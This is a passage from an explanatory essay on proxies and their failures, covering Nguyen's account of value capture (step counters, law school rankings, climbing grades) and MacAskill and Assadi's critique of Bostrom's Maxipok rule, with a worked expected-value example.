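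Fernández-Dols (2024) argues in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* that calling a proxy a success or a failure is usually a mistake. Abstract goals have many meanings, so no single measure can represent them, and what people call success depends on whether a social system is willing to maintain the illusion that it has reached its goal. If so, there may be no true utility function for a proxy to depart from. But Actual Balance needs only a partial ranking of states, and residents can judge that their street has become worse to live in without agreeing on exactly what "a good neighbourhood" means.

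### Value capture

The last two replies assume that people keep control of their proxies. Nguyen argues that they often lose it, through a process he calls value capture. It begins with someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing. She then encounters a simplified version of those values in her surroundings, often as a number, and it comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her circumstances.

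Nguyen describes a relative's long holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Value capture is different from measurement error. Someone who overestimates how much 10,000 steps do for her health has a false belief about her proxy, which she can correct by learning more about exercise. Someone whose values have been captured may know exactly how many steps she takes and how they affect her health, but her standard for a good day has changed, so a more accurate counter won't help. She may also be worse at noticing when the proxy fails, because she has stopped asking about the things it omits.

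Value capture is close to surrogation, in which managers treat a measure as the goal. But Nguyen also includes people who adopt a metric before they have formed a value of their own, and people who still describe their values in the old way but no longer act on them. For example, an academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and wisdom while judging every article by its citation count. Using a proxy is not value capture if the person remains in charge of it, as when someone counts steps for a few months, asks whether she feels better, and is prepared to stop if she doesn't.

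Nguyen's main evidence comes from other researchers' fieldwork. In *Engines of Anxiety*, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied online discussions among people applying to American law schools. Before *US News & World Report* began to rank the schools, applicants often had to think about what kind of legal career they wanted, because different schools had different missions. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Employers care about the rankings too, so an ambitious student might follow them for that reason alone. Nguyen acknowledges that some did, but reports that most seemed to care about the rankings directly. The Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, may be a clearer case, because governments became very keen to improve their positions although no concrete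 reward depended on them.

Neth thinks proxy failure explains why value capture is often bad. Nguyen instead argues that people flourish when they adjust their values in response to experience, which they can't do with a standard that someone else has fixed. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to climb routes with higher and higher difficulty grades and was miserable. He was much happier once he looked for elegant routes and tried to climb them gracefully. The grades could have measured difficulty perfectly and still been a bad goal for him. Neth's model can't represent this kind of harm because it takes true utility as fixed, whereas Nguyen was finding out what he valued by climbing.

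Defenders of metrics can answer that people often choose them freely. Someone may buy a Fitbit because she wants its targets to motivate her, and the game designer Jane McGonigal has argued that scores and levels can make dull tasks enjoyable. Nguyen agrees that value capture can be voluntary and is sometimes worth it. But he compares it to accepting the licence agreement for a phone, where the user consents to the whole agreement and has no control over its details.

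They can also say the solution is to choose better metrics. Nguyen doubts this will work for personal values. A large institution needs a measure that means the same thing everywhere and that strangers can apply without knowing the circumstances. Such a measure has to leave out the details that would make it suit a particular person. A better formula for ranking law schools would still produce the same ranking for someone who wants to be a corporate lawyer and someone who wants to campaign on immigration.

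The best defence is that large groups can't cooperate without simple shared targets. Nguyen accepts this for problems such as carbon emissions and vaccination. Even when his university's humanities departments chose their goals together, they settled on countable ones, such as a 5% increase in faculty posts, and left out creativity because they couldn't track it. He proposes that people should share some values with very large groups, share others with their local community, and hold others on their own, much as a federal country makes some laws nationally and others locally. On this view, a government can maximise vaccination rates without anyone adopting an official measure of a good family life.

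### Bostrom's "OK outcome"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This rule, called Maxipok, uses that probability as a proxy for the value of the whole future, and the proxy is disputed. An existential catastrophe is an event that causes the extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or permanently and drastically reduces what it could become.

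His main reason is how much a catastrophe would destroy. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he estimated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, it could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) would then save a hundred million lives on average. He offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb. It makes decisions far simpler because people only have to estimate one probability.

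The rule sorts all possible futures into two groups and ignores differences within each. Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. He suggested that we can expect this division because many sufficiently good civilisations might improve over time until they were close to the best possible.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that futures without a catastrophe could differ greatly in value, and that people can affect which of them comes about. They compare an act x with a baseline b, such as wasting the money or time available. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with a catastrophe counting as 0. The gain from x is

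[P(x) − P(b)] × K(b) + P(x) × [K(x) − K(b)].

The first part is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain from improving the future if there is no catastrophe, and Maxipok leaves it out.

In their example, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If the future without it is worth 100, the first part of the formula is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Forming the government therefore reduces expected value by 4, but Maxipok recommends it. This is the same error as treating all jobs as equally good when a policy makes the average job worse.

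MacAskill and Assadi consider several defences of the idea that futures fall into two groups. One is that every reasonably good civilisation eventually becomes nearly ideal, so a loss of 5% won't last. They reply that a permanent dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep his present aims.

Another defence of the rule of maximising humanity's chance of survival is that there may be a limit to how good the future can be, which most surviving civilisations would come close to. But critics of the rule find it implausible that there is also a limit to how bad the future can be. Without one, some futures could be much worse than others, and the rule would miss the value of making a terrible future less terrible. Even a tiny chance of an extremely bad future could make humanity's survival bad on average, which would count against the rule.

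The best uses of resources might also be thousands of times better than almost all others, so that any future without them would be nearly worthless by comparison. The paper leaves this open, but notes that different groups may divide up the resources. If those who use them in the best way control 30% of them, the future could have about 30% of the greatest possible value, which puts it in neither of the two groups of futures.

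Even if such differences are possible, people today can affect them only if their actions have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think today's actions could. For example, an advanced AI system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself indefinitely and check the copies against stored originals to make sure its goals hadn't changed. They think values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to become extinct. This is their judgement, since nobody has data on how long such a constitution would last.

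A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* replies that most permanent changes of this kind that took us away from the best futures would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, so they would count as existential catastrophes and anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. The commenter accepts some exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but thinks the rule could still guide many decisions.

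If Maxipok is a rule of thumb, one invented case in which it fails doesn't refute it. It should be judged by how often it recommends the wrong act and how much harm that does. The nurse's hospital could check its score this way by examining a sample of patients, but nobody can examine a sample of distant futures. MacAskill and Assadi's alternative is to consider any event in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This includes what Maxipok omits, but people then have to estimate the value of the future as well as the chance of a catastrophe. In the example of the world government, Maxipok is right to recommend the government if it would make the future less than 1% less valuable, and wrong if the loss would be greater.
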